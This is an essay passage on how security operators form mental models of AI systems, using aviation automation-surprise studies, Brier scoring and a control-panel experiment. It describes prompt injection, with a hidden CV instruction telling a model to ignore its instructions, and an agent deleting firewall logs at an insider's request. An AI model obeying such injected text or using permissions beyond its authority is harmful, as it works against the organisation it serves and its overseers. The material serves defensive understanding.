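# How security operators understand AI systems, and why they fail to predict what those systems do

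## What security operators have to predict, and what a mental model is

Security operators run, monitor or defend an organisation's computer systems and have to act on what those systems do. Many of them work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks and handles alerts from monitoring software. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. Analysts read alerts and decide which ones point to a real attack, engineers build and maintain the detection systems, red teamers attack their own organisation to find its blind spots, and a manager or chief information security officer oversees the rest. A large share of the alerts are false, and analysts spend much of their time ruling them out.

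Learned systems, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules that someone wrote out, have entered this work from two sides. Operators use them as tools for finding attacks. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, put questions to 444 people in monitoring and security roles; 79% used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. Operators also have to protect organisations that have deployed such systems for other purposes, such as answering customers, reading mail or approving purchases. In Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, 78% of practitioners used AI in their own defence and 76% said their team had a role in governing AI across the whole enterprise. Many operators, then, are in both positions at once. (The percentages deserve some caution. SANS (2026), the training institute that ran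 the survey, lists fourteen sponsors, Microsoft and Google among them, and both sell such tools.)

Operators in the two positions need to predict different things. An analyst with an alert-sorting tool needs to predict when the tool will miss an attack. An administrator whose company has given an assistant access to its mail needs to predict what the assistant will do when a stranger's message contains instructions. In both cases, the questions are what people have to know about a model's inner workings and its behaviour to predict what it will do, and whether training, better tools or readings of the model's internals help them predict it more accurately.

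### What a language model does with its input

Most of the systems at issue contain a language model, and a few facts about these models matter for anyone trying to predict them.

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Further training on examples and ratings turns the model into an assistant. The finished model is a collection of these weights, often many billions of them, and has no line that an administrator could read to find out how it treats a phishing email.

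The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The same input can therefore produce different outputs, and an assistant that refused a request on Monday may carry it out on Tuesday. In many cases, the best an operator can do is predict how often the system will do something.

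Apart from its training, a model has only its context to work from in a given run. The context is a single stream of tokens that holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside text the application has fetched, such as an email, a web page or a log file. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this is a security problem because the model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data and only ever predicts the next token. Suppose a recruiter's system tells a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The model may do so, even though the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system. This attack is called prompt injection, in which text placed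 in material a model reads works as an instruction.

A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when the software around it turns some of that text into actions through tools, such as running commands, sending mail or calling other services. The agent's permissions limit what a bad output can do. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives an example. A company gives an agent broad write access to the file system so that it can install software patches. An insider asks the agent to apply a security patch on all machines and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. Its permissions allow it to delete the logs, even though the insider is not in the IT group that has the right to do so.

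David C argues that developers may never fully close this vulnerability, and recommends limiting the damage with ordinary code that constrains what the system can do. One rule of thumb in the post is that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Training models on more injection attacks may not fix the problem. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported in November on research in which such training left agents easier to hijack.

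### Mental models

People predict what a machine will do using an internal picture of it, which psychologists and engineers have long called a mental model. In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) reviewed the term's use in fields from manual control to cognitive science, found surprisingly few explicit definitions, and proposed one based on what mental models are for. They defined a mental model as whatever enables a person to describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it functions and why it is in its present state, and predict its future states. An administrator with a good mental model of the patching agent could say what the agent is for and what it consists of, why it is opening a particular file now, and what it will do if the next request mentions the firewall logs.

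Rouse and Morris warned that if "mental model" covers everything an operator knows, researchers will conclude only that people "have to know something in order to perform their tasks". They conceded that their own definition did not remove this danger. But it does name separate abilities, and a person can have one without another. For example, someone may describe the patching agent perfectly and still be wrong about the logs.

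Researchers can't see a mental model, but they can ask people about it or infer it from what people do. Doyle and Ford (1997), in *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research*, point out that people who have to report their mental models may not know what is in them, may make up an answer on the spot, or may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Rouse and Morris cite four studies that inferred the model by fitting equations to people's control actions or explicit predictions, and in all four the inferred model differed systematically from the true one. Doyle and Ford add that people can simulate only the simplest mental models in their heads without error. So a fluent account of a system is weak evidence that the speaker can predict it, and it is better to ask for the prediction itself.

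According to David C's post, many security professionals with experience of web applications think of prompt injection as a relative of SQL injection, an older attack in which a web form passes an attacker's text to a database and the database runs it as a command. In both attacks, data ends up working as instructions, but this mental model leads to a wrong prediction about how to prevent prompt injection. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the input as a command. Someone who relies on the analogy will expect a comparable fix for language models and may build systems as if it existed.

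A mental model can cover a system's internals, which are what happens inside it, and its behaviour, which is what it does in given conditions. A tenant may know from experience that running the kettle and the heater together cuts off the power in the kitchen. This is knowledge of behaviour, and it is enough to predict what happens with those two appliances. An electrician who knows the circuit breaker's limit and each appliance's load can also predict what will happen with a tumble dryer that nobody has plugged in yet. But an electrician using the wiring plan of the wrong flat will predict less well than the tenant. A picture of the internals can be useful without being literally true. Cooper (2003), in *Applying Cognitive Science to the Teaching of Science*, recalls an observation from the 1980s that students think of current either as water flowing through a pipe or as a crowd moving along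 a corridor, and that they use these pictures to predict how an extra battery or resistor will affect a circuit.

The device model is the part of a mental model that covers a system's inner parts and their connections. A language model's internals, in the strict sense, are its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular text). Few operators look at these. Much of what an operator can learn about how the system works concerns what surrounds the model, including which texts enter the context, which tools the model can call, and whose permissions it uses. Instructions and outside text share one stream, which is also a fact about internals, and an operator can learn this without inspecting any weights.

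### Anticipation, detection and explanation

Anticipation means stating before the event what a system will do in a given situation. An engineer anticipates the patching agent's behavior if she writes down, before anyone has tried it, that the agent will delete the logs when someone attaches that request to a legitimate one. An analyst who notices an hour later that the logs are gone has detected the incident. A colleague who reads the agent's records the following week and traces the deletion to its write access has explained it. Explaining the incident is much easier than anticipating it, because the colleague already knows which of many possible actions the agent took.

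SOCs are organised mainly around detection. When Crowley asked what triggers a response, 86% named alerts from endpoint security software, 78% automated alerts from the central log system and 77% reports from users. Hunting for threats that no alert had flagged was named by 63%, and even hunters are mostly looking for an attacker who has already got in. For ten years running, the most common measure of a SOC's work has been the number of incidents it has handled. Teams also check their AI tools mostly after the fact. In Bromiley's survey, 52% ran periodic reviews and 49% did post-mortems after incidents, while 25% tracked what share of real threats the AI had caught. Two-thirds said that an AI tool had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year. Some of them may have seen it coming, so that figure doesn't show how many had what aviation researchers call an automation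 surprise, in which an automated system departs from its operator's expectations.

Security teams need to anticipate what an AI agent might do even if they can contain the damage. ASD's ACSC and its partners write that organisations "must therefore anticipate what could go wrong", and they also advise them to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. This further advice is sound partly because it is hard to anticipate what could go wrong. But whoever decides which permissions to withhold from the patching agent, and which logs to copy somewhere the agent cannot reach, is still acting on a guess about what it might do.

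### Scoring a forecast

Anticipation has the advantage that one can mark it. The operator writes down a probability before the event and compares it with the outcome afterwards. The usual tool comes from meteorology: Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed averaging the squared differences between forecast and outcome. For events that either happen or do not, the common modern form is

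B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability the operator gave to event i, xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and n is the number of forecasts. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, and 1 means complete certainty and complete error every time. (Brier summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so the original scale runs from 0 to 2.)

Suppose two operators forecast whether the patching agent will delete the firewall logs if someone slips in a request to do so. The confident operator puts the chance at 5%, and the cautious one puts it at 40%. Colleagues then make the request ten times on a test system. The results may differ between runs because the model samples its outputs.

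| Operator | Forecast | Penalty if it deletes the logs | Penalty if it does not | Mean score, 3 deletions in 10 | Mean score, 1 deletion in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.2725 | 0.0925 |
| Cautious | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Says 50% every time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The confident operator does worse than someone who answers 50% to everything if there are three deletions, but much better if there is only one. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to back them up is "fooling nobody but himself". If an event has a true chance q and the operator says p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. An operator therefore does best by writing down what he or she believes, whether that is cautious or confident.

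An operator can know how often an agent misbehaves without knowing when it will. An operator who knew the rate was three in ten and forecast 30% every time would score 0.21. In Brier's own example of ten real forecasts, it also rained three times, but the forecaster scored 0.095 on the scale used here by telling most of the wet days from the dry ones. A test of foresight therefore has to compare the operator's score with the score from always forecasting the base rate. It also needs situations in which the outcome is uncertain. If an incident occurs once in a thousand cases, someone who always answers "never" gets an almost perfect 0.001 without foreseeing anything. The score also penalizes a missed attack and a false alarm equally when the forecasts are off by the same amount, although no SOC would treat them as equally serious.

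Giving good probabilities may be hard to teach. Bromiley, who also teaches security courses, said in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) that a classroom can teach failure modes and what to verify before acting, but not calibration, or "how much doubt a given output has earned". In Bromiley's judgement as a teacher, which is not based on a measurement, students learn calibration through repeated practice where mistakes do little harm.

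### Where the evidence comes from

Few studies of any kind on this subject have included defenders. Thurner and colleagues list four earlier studies of practitioners and machine learning in SOCs, with between 6 and 21 participants each. Their own study has 25, all with experience of language models and ten from the researchers' own network. Most of these practitioners valued the models for routine work such as report writing but rejected them for core decisions such as detection, and they worried that colleagues would miss attacks by relying on a model too much. They repeatedly brought up prompt injection, although the interviewers had left it out. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes the use of an AI assistant in a live SOC, cites a few more studies, including a test of incident summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. These studies show what defenders think of the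 tools and how they use them, but provide little evidence on whether an analyst can predict what a model will do.

Most of the evidence on how well people predict automated systems comes from studies of people outside security, such as airline pilots, students, software engineers and crowd workers paid by the task. Some recent studies use AI models in place of the human predictor. Researchers who work with language models measure simulatability, which is how accurately an observer can predict a model's output on an input whose output the observer has not seen. How far such results carry over to a SOC depends on the case. A pilot trains for years on one type of aircraft, whereas an analyst's vendor may replace the model overnight. Crowd workers predicting a model's answers, unlike analysts, have no logs or colleagues to consult and no attacker choosing the inputs.

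## Pilots and the Boeing 737 flight computer

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, found that experienced airline pilots often could not say what the automation would do next. Pilots should find their machines easier to predict than security analysts find theirs, because pilots train for a long time on one type of aircraft and engineers wrote out the rules an autopilot follows.

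Their report, written for NASA, covers the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300. Pilots type a route into this computer, with altitudes and speeds along the way, and it can then fly that route. For quick changes, such as a new heading from air traffic control, they turn knobs on a separate panel. The system's response to an input depends on its mode. In vertical speed mode, the aircraft climbs or descends at the rate the pilot has dialled in, while in vertical navigation mode it follows the altitudes and speeds in the typed route. A small display in front of each pilot names the active modes. The system makes some mode changes without any command from the pilot, for instance when the aircraft reaches its target altitude or its speed leaves the target range.

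Sarter and Woods use the term mode awareness for a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what an automated system does. A pilot who loses it is likely to experience an automation surprise. Woods and Sarter (1998) later concluded in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that surprises are most likely when three things coincide: the system acts without an immediately preceding command, its users have gaps in their mental models, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. Crews mostly discover the problem from the aircraft's behavior, such as when it flies through an altitude where they expected it to level off, and by then they may have little time to recover.

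Their most serious example is an Airbus that crashed at Bangalore in 1990. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude when the pilot selected a lower one, the selection also switched it to open descent, a mode in which the engines go to idle and the automation does not apply any altitude limits in the programmed route. The crew discovered the mode change ten seconds before impact.

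### What surprised the pilots

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. It contained two statements from an earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots by Earl Wiener, a researcher on cockpit automation. Of the respondents, 67% agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were still modes and features they did not understand. Among pilots with less than 1,200 hours on the aircraft, the figures were 79% and 51%. Fewer than half of the more experienced pilots agreed with the first statement, and two-thirds disagreed with the second.

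These percentages are a rough guide at best. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a story to tell may have been more likely to reply. Their answers may also reflect what pilots tell each other. *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* (Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, 1999) reports a survey that put many of Wiener's statements to 757 and 767 pilots at another airline. The 562 usable replies closely matched Wiener's from a decade earlier, although the later pilots had more than twice the experience on the aircraft. The follow-up draft *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation* describes interviews with pilots about to train on a highly automated Airbus. Those who had never flown an automated aircraft voiced the same concerns as those who had.

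The incidents that pilots described are more informative. Sarter and Woods asked each pilot for as many as they could remember and sorted them by theme. The largest group, with 63 reports, concerned vertical navigation. Many pilots could not picture the descent path the computer had calculated, so they could not tell when the aircraft would start down or how steeply. One crew had entered a cruising altitude of 31,000 feet, but air traffic control had them level off at 29,000, and they left the old figure in the computer. At the point where the display showed the descent beginning, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots before the crew worked out why. Once they started the descent themselves, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

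Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. Most often, the aircraft was climbing or descending at a rate the pilot had chosen, its speed drifted out of range, and the system switched to a mode that gave priority to speed. The rate of climb or descent could then change dramatically. Nine reports described changes that pilots entered on one page of the computer but that did not carry over to another. If a pilot lowered the cruising speed, the descent page kept the old figure, and at the start of the descent the aircraft would speed up when the pilot expected it to slow down.

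Data entry accounted for 54 reports, and the cause was often the software rather than anyone's understanding of flight. The airline was using three slightly different versions at the same time. When air traffic control told a crew to cross a certain point at a certain altitude, the correct format for entering the instruction depended on the version. A pilot who used another version's format got the message "Invalid Entry", which didn't indicate the correct one. This often happened under time pressure during the approach, and in some cases it contributed to the aircraft breaking an altitude limit. Security analysts may face a similar problem when a vendor replaces an AI model, possibly without an error message.

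### An hour in the simulator

A survey of surprises can't measure how well pilots predict the system, so Sarter and Woods tested 20 pilots in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in automated aircraft, and six were about to finish their training. Each flew a 60-minute route, approximately, from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as both the other pilot and air traffic control. The researchers built the flight around the problems from the survey. An observer introduced failures and, in quiet moments, asked questions such as what the mode display would show next.

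Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, setting up a holding pattern or preparing an instrument approach, but more than 14 performed inadequately on seven other tasks.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Abort the take-off at 40 knots | 4 of 20 would disconnect the autothrottle straight away |
| Predict the mode display during take-off | 5 of 20 named both of the main indications |
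| Say when the go-around mode becomes available on landing | 5 of 20 knew the altitude |
| Leave the approach mode once the aircraft is following the runway's radio signals | 3 of 20 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
| Explain how the system holds its speed in two kinds of automatic descent | 9 of 20 for one kind, 8 for the other |
| Say where each kind of descent ends | 12 of 20 for one kind, 9 for the other |
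| Say what happens if the signal for the descent path fails | 54% above 1,500 feet; only 15% knew what differs below it |

(Sarter and Woods evidently counted a pilot as falling short on the last three tasks if either half of the answer was wrong.)

The questions about the mode display came closest to testing whether pilots could anticipate what the system would do. When asked what the display shows during the take-off run, 12 of the 20 pilots named one of the two main indications and three could not name either. Pilots are supposed to use these indications to check that the system is working properly, which is hard to do without knowing what should appear.

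The failure of the descent signal also tested whether pilots would notice a fault. When the signal failed, its indicator and guidance bars disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods did not time them exactly, but concluded that removing something from a display may be a poor way to alert pilots to a fault.

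### Stopping at 40 knots

The aborted take-off shows how a reasonable plan can fail because of one fact about the machine. On a normal take-off, the autothrottle, which controls engine power by moving the thrust levers, works as follows:

1. The pilot pushes the thrust levers part of the way forward and presses a button.
2. The autothrottle takes over and moves the levers to take-off power. Below 64 knots it stays in charge of them, so if the pilot pulls them back and lets go, it moves them forward again.
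3. At 64 knots the display changes to "THR HOLD". From then on the levers stay wherever the pilot puts them.

Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abort the take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 said they would pull the thrust levers back, use reverse thrust and brake manually. This would work at 70 knots, but at 40 knots the autothrottle still controls the levers. Unless the pilot disconnects it first, it can move the levers forward again and return the engines to take-off power while the pilot is trying to stop.

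The researchers then asked whether the pilots would also disconnect the autothrottle. Three of the 16 realised they had left this out, and two were unsure and said they would hold the levers back "just in case". Sarter and Woods doubt that a pilot who did not expect the levers to move would think of this in a real emergency. However, the pilots were describing what they would do, and in a real emergency some might have felt the levers push against their hands and reacted in time.

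By the researchers' count, 13 of the 20 pilots did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during take-off. Another three could describe it correctly, and would have passed a written exam on it, but had not used this knowledge in their plan. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, meaning facts that a person can recite but does not think of when they matter.

Of the four who gave the right answer, one did not know the reason and believed that disconnecting the autothrottle was simply standard procedure. That pilot would have stopped the aircraft as reliably as the other three. Knowing what to do in a given situation can be enough, at least as long as someone has foreseen the situation and written the procedure. (A control panel experiment, described in the next section, examined when knowledge of the internal parts adds something.)

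### Experience, training and displays

Experience helped on three tasks, where Sarter and Woods saw major differences between the 14 experienced pilots and the six trainees. For example, nine of the experienced pilots could say what the system does when a pilot demands too steep a climb, but none of the trainees could. Five of the trainees forgot at least once to switch on a mode after typing in a new target, so the computer did not act on it. Only two of the experienced pilots made this mistake, once each.

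None of those three tasks was among the seven on which most pilots fell short. A likely reason is that everyday flying gives pilots practice at common tasks but little at rare ones, such as aborting a take-off below 64 knots. However, groups of 14 and six were too small to show anything but a large difference, so experience could still have a smaller benefit on the hard tasks.

Pilots may also fail to notice what they don't know. They can get by with a few familiar modes, and when the computer becomes confusing they can go back to the simpler panel. "I never knew that I did not know this," one of them said after the simulator flight. Sarter and Woods found more problems, and more serious ones, than the survey answers had led them to expect, especially among experienced pilots. They take this as a sign of overconfidence, though it isn't proof, because they compared one group's answers with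 another group's performance.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300, and thought the training relied too much on recipes for particular tasks. They wanted pilots to learn how the parts of the system work together as a whole and to practise using what they know in realistic situations, because teaching more facts would only give pilots more knowledge that they fail to apply when they need it. They also wanted training to continue after pilots had started flying passengers, with simulator practice for rare situations. Airlines have often left this learning to chance. According to FlightGlobal, more than 40% of pilots said they got most of their training on the flight computer during regular airline flights.

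They also suggested signalling mode changes by sound or touch, since pilots' eyes are already busy, and displaying a history of what the system has done and a projection of what it will do next. They conceded that such a projection is difficult because it depends on future events. They also recommended having fewer modes. Later evidence suggests that making the existing display a little more conspicuous does not solve the problem. Boeing's displays draw a green box around a mode when it changes, but pilots still missed 30 to 40% of the changes, according to a report by Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008).

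The US Federal Aviation Administration reviewed automated flight decks for two years and concluded that they often surprise pilots but, as Learmount reported, it could not find a single solution.

### Finding a surprise before a pilot does

Because engineers wrote the rules of an autopilot, a computer can search those rules for surprises. Rushby (2002) described how to do this in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*. An analyst writes down both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model of it as state machines, which are lists of possible states with rules for how each event moves the system from one state to another. A program then runs the two side by side through every possible sequence of events and reports any sequence after which they disagree. This exhaustive search is called model checking.

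Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which airline crews flew simulators. One captain had to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. Setting that altitude armed a function called altitude capture, which should end the climb at the target. Shortly before the aircraft got there, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. The aircraft climbed past 5,000 feet, and the captain said "Oops, it didn't arm". The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

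In fact, capture had armed. As the aircraft neared the target, the autopilot began to level off and simultaneously disarmed capture, which was no longer needed once levelling-off had begun. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the rate-of-climb wheel. This cancelled the levelling-off, and nothing was left to stop the climb.

Three states and two events are enough to reproduce this:

| Autopilot's state | If the aircraft nears the target altitude | If the pilot selects a rate of climb |
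|---|---|---|
| Armed: climbing, will stop at the target | Levelling off | Armed |
| Levelling off: will stop at the target | Levelling off | Unlimited |
| Unlimited: climbing, will not stop | Unlimited | Unlimited |

A pilot could reasonably have a simpler model in which capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target. In that model, the aircraft "will stop", and neither event changes this. The two descriptions match while the autopilot is armed or levelling off.

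The search begins with the autopilot armed and the pilot expecting it to stop at the target. Selecting a rate of climb changes nothing. When the plane nears the target, the autopilot moves to "levelling off", which still matches what the pilot expects. The program then tries both events again from this state. If the pilot now selects a rate of climb, the autopilot moves to "unlimited", but the pilot still expects it to stop. The program has found a disagreement and prints the sequence that led to it, which is what happened to the captain: arm capture, near the target, select a rate of climb.

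Rushby's own version had a few more states and events, and the search took 0.24 seconds. Two other researchers had already studied the rules by hand, found the same flaw and proposed a repair. When Rushby entered the repair, the program found that this change created a new surprise, because a pilot who told the aircraft to hold its current altitude would now disarm capture without knowing it. A third surprise followed, and the program reported that the two descriptions always agreed only after further changes.

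The method can also test displays. Rushby added a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether capture is armed, and the program found many disagreements. Rushby then added a light that shows whether capture is armed and had the pilot look at it before every action. After that, no action by the pilot led to a surprise, even though the pilot's memory was no better.

The program covers every sequence that the two descriptions allow, while test flights in a simulator can cover only a small fraction of what might happen. But its results depend on those descriptions. Rushby did not claim that the example matched the real autopilot exactly, and the pilot's model was a plausible guess rather than a measurement. The method also can't show whether a pilot will be too busy to look at the light.

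### When nobody can write the table

The search requires a written description of how the machine moves between states, and that description must be small enough to search. An autopilot's designers can provide one, although Hutchins and colleagues note that the full logic diagrams take up dozens of pages and are probably too complex for the designers themselves to understand easily. No one has such a description for a language model, because its weights are not organized into states with names like "armed" and "levelling off".

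In principle, one could list every input instead. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 to the power of 1,000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, a number with about 4,700 digits. Rushby wrote that such programs routinely examine tens of millions of states. Some techniques can handle vastly more, but none can handle a number this large.

Rushby keeps the search small by leaving out detail. The example records whether the aircraft is close to its target but not its exact altitude, because the capture rules don't depend on it. An analyst could similarly sort an AI assistant's incoming emails into those that contain an instruction and those that don't, but no designer wrote a rule that makes the assistant treat all emails in one group alike. It may ignore an instruction in one wording and follow it in another, and the analyst doesn't know in advance which differences matter. The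 assistant's output also varies from run to run, so a table would need a measured probability for each action.

Part of the method still works for AI agents. Rushby's description of the autopilot is deliberately loose and allows sequences of events that are physically impossible. The real autopilot does only some of what the loose version allows, so if the loose version contains no surprises, neither does the real one. A security team can do the same by assuming that the language model may request any action at any time, and then describing only the ordinary software around it, such as its tools and permissions. For the patching agent with write access to the whole file system, the search would find the deletion of the firewall logs in one step. If the team removes write access to the logs and the search finds no other route to them, the logs are safe from the agent, whatever the model does.

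This is a good way to decide on permissions, but it only shows what the agent could do. An operator can't use it to estimate how likely the agent is to delete the logs when someone slips in a request to do so.

### Who or what is at fault

After an accident, people tend to blame either the crew or the automation. In the typical replies Woods and Sarter collected, designers said that the system had "performed as designed" and that the crew had behaved erratically, while others complained that there was too much automation. Woods and Sarter reject both explanations and see these accidents as breakdowns in coordination between people and machines. The Bureau of Air Safety Investigation's *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998), based on replies from 1,268 pilots in the Asia-Pacific region, likewise treats such difficulties as induced by the system, not as the fault of pilots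 alone.

If surprises come from the shortcomings of individuals, an organisation should train them better or remind them to pay attention. If surprises come from the way people and machines work together, it should also change the displays, the rules of the automation and the conditions in which people use it. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, has argued for the second view. In his talk *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (2019), he traced the two approaches to different ideas about the nature of cognition.

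*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) compares two accounts. In the first, by Parasuraman and Manzey, people come to trust a reliable machine too much, stop checking it closely and lose track of what is going on. In the second, a sensemaking account by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, people interpret what they see in light of what they already believe about the situation. They are surprised when an observation no longer fits, and they then have to find a new interpretation, often from ambiguous information. A faulty mental model plays a part in this account too, but it is to be expected when people work with a complex machine that gives them poor feedback. The first account, which focuses on the individual, therefore blames excessive trust rather than a faulty model as such.

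De Boer and Dekker tested the two accounts with a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, 180 of whom described their most recent automation surprise. They derived three predictions from the accounts, and the pilots' answers favoured sensemaking on all three. Automation surprises are common but mostly harmless. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts estimated from the same survey that each pilot has about three a year.

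If surprises come from trusting the machine too much, a surprise should reduce that trust considerably, but 59% of the pilots said their trust had not changed. Pilots who have stopped paying attention should need an alarm or a colleague to alert them, but 89% said they had noticed the problem themselves. Pilots could name more than one cause, and 19% named a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems, while De Boer and Dekker give 12% for too much trust.

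This last comparison is weak. The 12% for too much trust is 38 of the 315 causes that pilots named, while the 19% for lack of knowledge appears to be a share of the 180 events. As a share of events, too much trust comes to 21%, slightly more than lack of knowledge. By far the most common answer, at 63%, was a system malfunction. De Boer and Dekker count this as evidence that pilots misunderstood the system, because certified aircraft systems seldom break down. They may well be right, but the pilots did not say they had misunderstood it, and nobody checked what had happened in each case.

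The answers about discovery are also weak evidence because pilots can't report surprises they never noticed, and inattentive pilots would miss more of them. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that people may prefer to remember having solved a problem on their own. The survey somewhat supports the sensemaking account, mainly through the answers about trust, but it can't settle the dispute.

The reports Sarter and Woods collected about the three software versions are harder to blame on individual pilots. Those pilots had often typed an instruction in a format that was correct for another version of the same computer. Neither paying more attention nor trusting the computer less would have told them the right format. The airline could have prevented the problem by using only one version.

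## A control panel experiment on when knowing the inside helps

Sarter and Woods wanted pilots to learn how the parts of the flight computer work together, because a pilot who knows only recipes is stuck when none applies. Ten years earlier, Kieras and Bovair, two psychologists at the University of Arizona, had tested whether such knowledge makes people better at operating a machine. *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1983) begins with two strong but conflicting intuitions. It seems obvious that operators should know how their equipment works, but almost anyone can make an overseas phone call, and very few people know how the telephone system connects it.

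Their hypothesis was that knowing the inside of a device helps only if it lets the operator work out what to do.

### The phaser bank

They built a small control panel with a power switch, a selector, two firing buttons and four indicator lights. The task was to make one of the lights flash. Half of the 40 participants learned the steps by rote. The other half first learned a device model, in which the panel controlled the "phaser bank" (a set of energy weapons) on the starship from *Star Trek*. A diagram showed how power flowed through it:

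ship's power → energy booster → main or secondary accumulator → phaser bank

The power switch lets power into the booster, which feeds both accumulators. The selector connects one accumulator to the phaser bank, and each accumulator has its own firing button. The lights show whether the power is on, the booster and main accumulator are working, and the phasers are firing, but there is no light for the secondary accumulator.

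Both groups then had the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. In some malfunctions the operator could still fire by using the other accumulator, and in others the right response was to report an error and shut down. Participants had to perform each procedure correctly three times in a row before moving on. Immediately after training, they took a 16-trial test without the diagram, then took it again with instructions to look for shortcuts. About a week later, 37 of them returned for a third test.

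Suppose the command is to fire from the main accumulator, and the main accumulator is broken. The training procedure is to turn on the power, set the selector to "main", press the main firing button, see that nothing happens, and then do the same with the secondary accumulator. Someone who knows the diagram can reason as follows:

1. The booster's light comes on, so the booster works and is receiving power.
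2. The main accumulator's light stays dark. The booster is supplying it with power, so the accumulator itself must be broken, and its firing button will do nothing.
3. The phaser bank can also draw on the secondary accumulator. This has no light, so the only way to find out whether it works is to try it.
4. The operator therefore sets the selector to "secondary" and presses the secondary firing button.

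This saves two steps. It also means that the operator knows the main button will fail before pressing it, which is anticipation on a small scale. The same reasoning covers other malfunctions:

| What the operator sees | What has failed | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The booster's light stays dark | The booster, so nothing beyond it gets power | Report an error and shut down |
| The booster's light is on, the main accumulator's is dark | The main accumulator | Try the secondary accumulator |
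| Both lights are on, but the phasers don't fire from the main accumulator | The phaser bank | Report an error and shut down, because the other accumulator can't help |

The rote group had to remember each of these as a separate list of steps.

### What the diagram was worth

The diagram group learned a procedure in 194 seconds on average, and the rote group in 270. The gap was widest for the two procedures that introduced switching to the other accumulator, which took the rote group two to three times as long. Across the three tests, the diagram group responded correctly in 80% of trials and the rote group in 67%. The diagram group was also faster, taking 16.8 seconds to carry out procedures as taught, compared with 20.1 for the rote group. Kieras and Bovair put the typical improvement at 20%.

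The difference in shortcuts was much larger. A quarter of the trials allowed one, and the diagram group took it in 40% of those trials, compared with 8% for the rote group. This result is the most relevant to prediction. Participants weren't asked for forecasts, but a person who skips a button is acting on the belief that it won't work.

However, participants spent 1,141 seconds (about 19 minutes) learning the diagram and saved about 760 seconds on the ten procedures. Someone who needed only those ten would have finished training sooner without the diagram.

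The diagram also didn't help with every fault. A week later, when the booster had failed, 72% of the diagram group took the shortcut and shut down at once, compared with 32% of the rote group. But when the main accumulator had failed, as in the example above, only 8 of the 18 people in the diagram group responded correctly, compared with 10 of the 19 in the rote group. Both groups did badly when the phaser bank itself had failed. Most people also tried the second accumulator, although the lights already showed that the fault was further along. They seem to have simplified the malfunction procedures to trying the other accumulator.

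The diagram group was also more likely to give up without pressing the firing button. Going by the percentages in the report, it did this about 49 times and the rote group about 15 times. Kieras and Bovair concede that a device model can make some aspects of performance worse.

### Thinking aloud

The starship story might have helped only because it made the task more interesting or easier to remember. Kieras and Bovair therefore ran a second experiment with ten new participants, five of whom studied the diagram first. None of the ten received procedures, so they had to work out how to operate the panel while thinking aloud.

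Firing from the main accumulator takes at least seven actions, and the five people with the diagram needed 7.4 on average at their first attempt. Four of the five people without it found the secondary accumulator first, and they needed 26 actions to fire from it, although it takes only five. In the first round of malfunctions, people with the diagram tried 9.2 actions per malfunction, compared with 23.1 for those without it.

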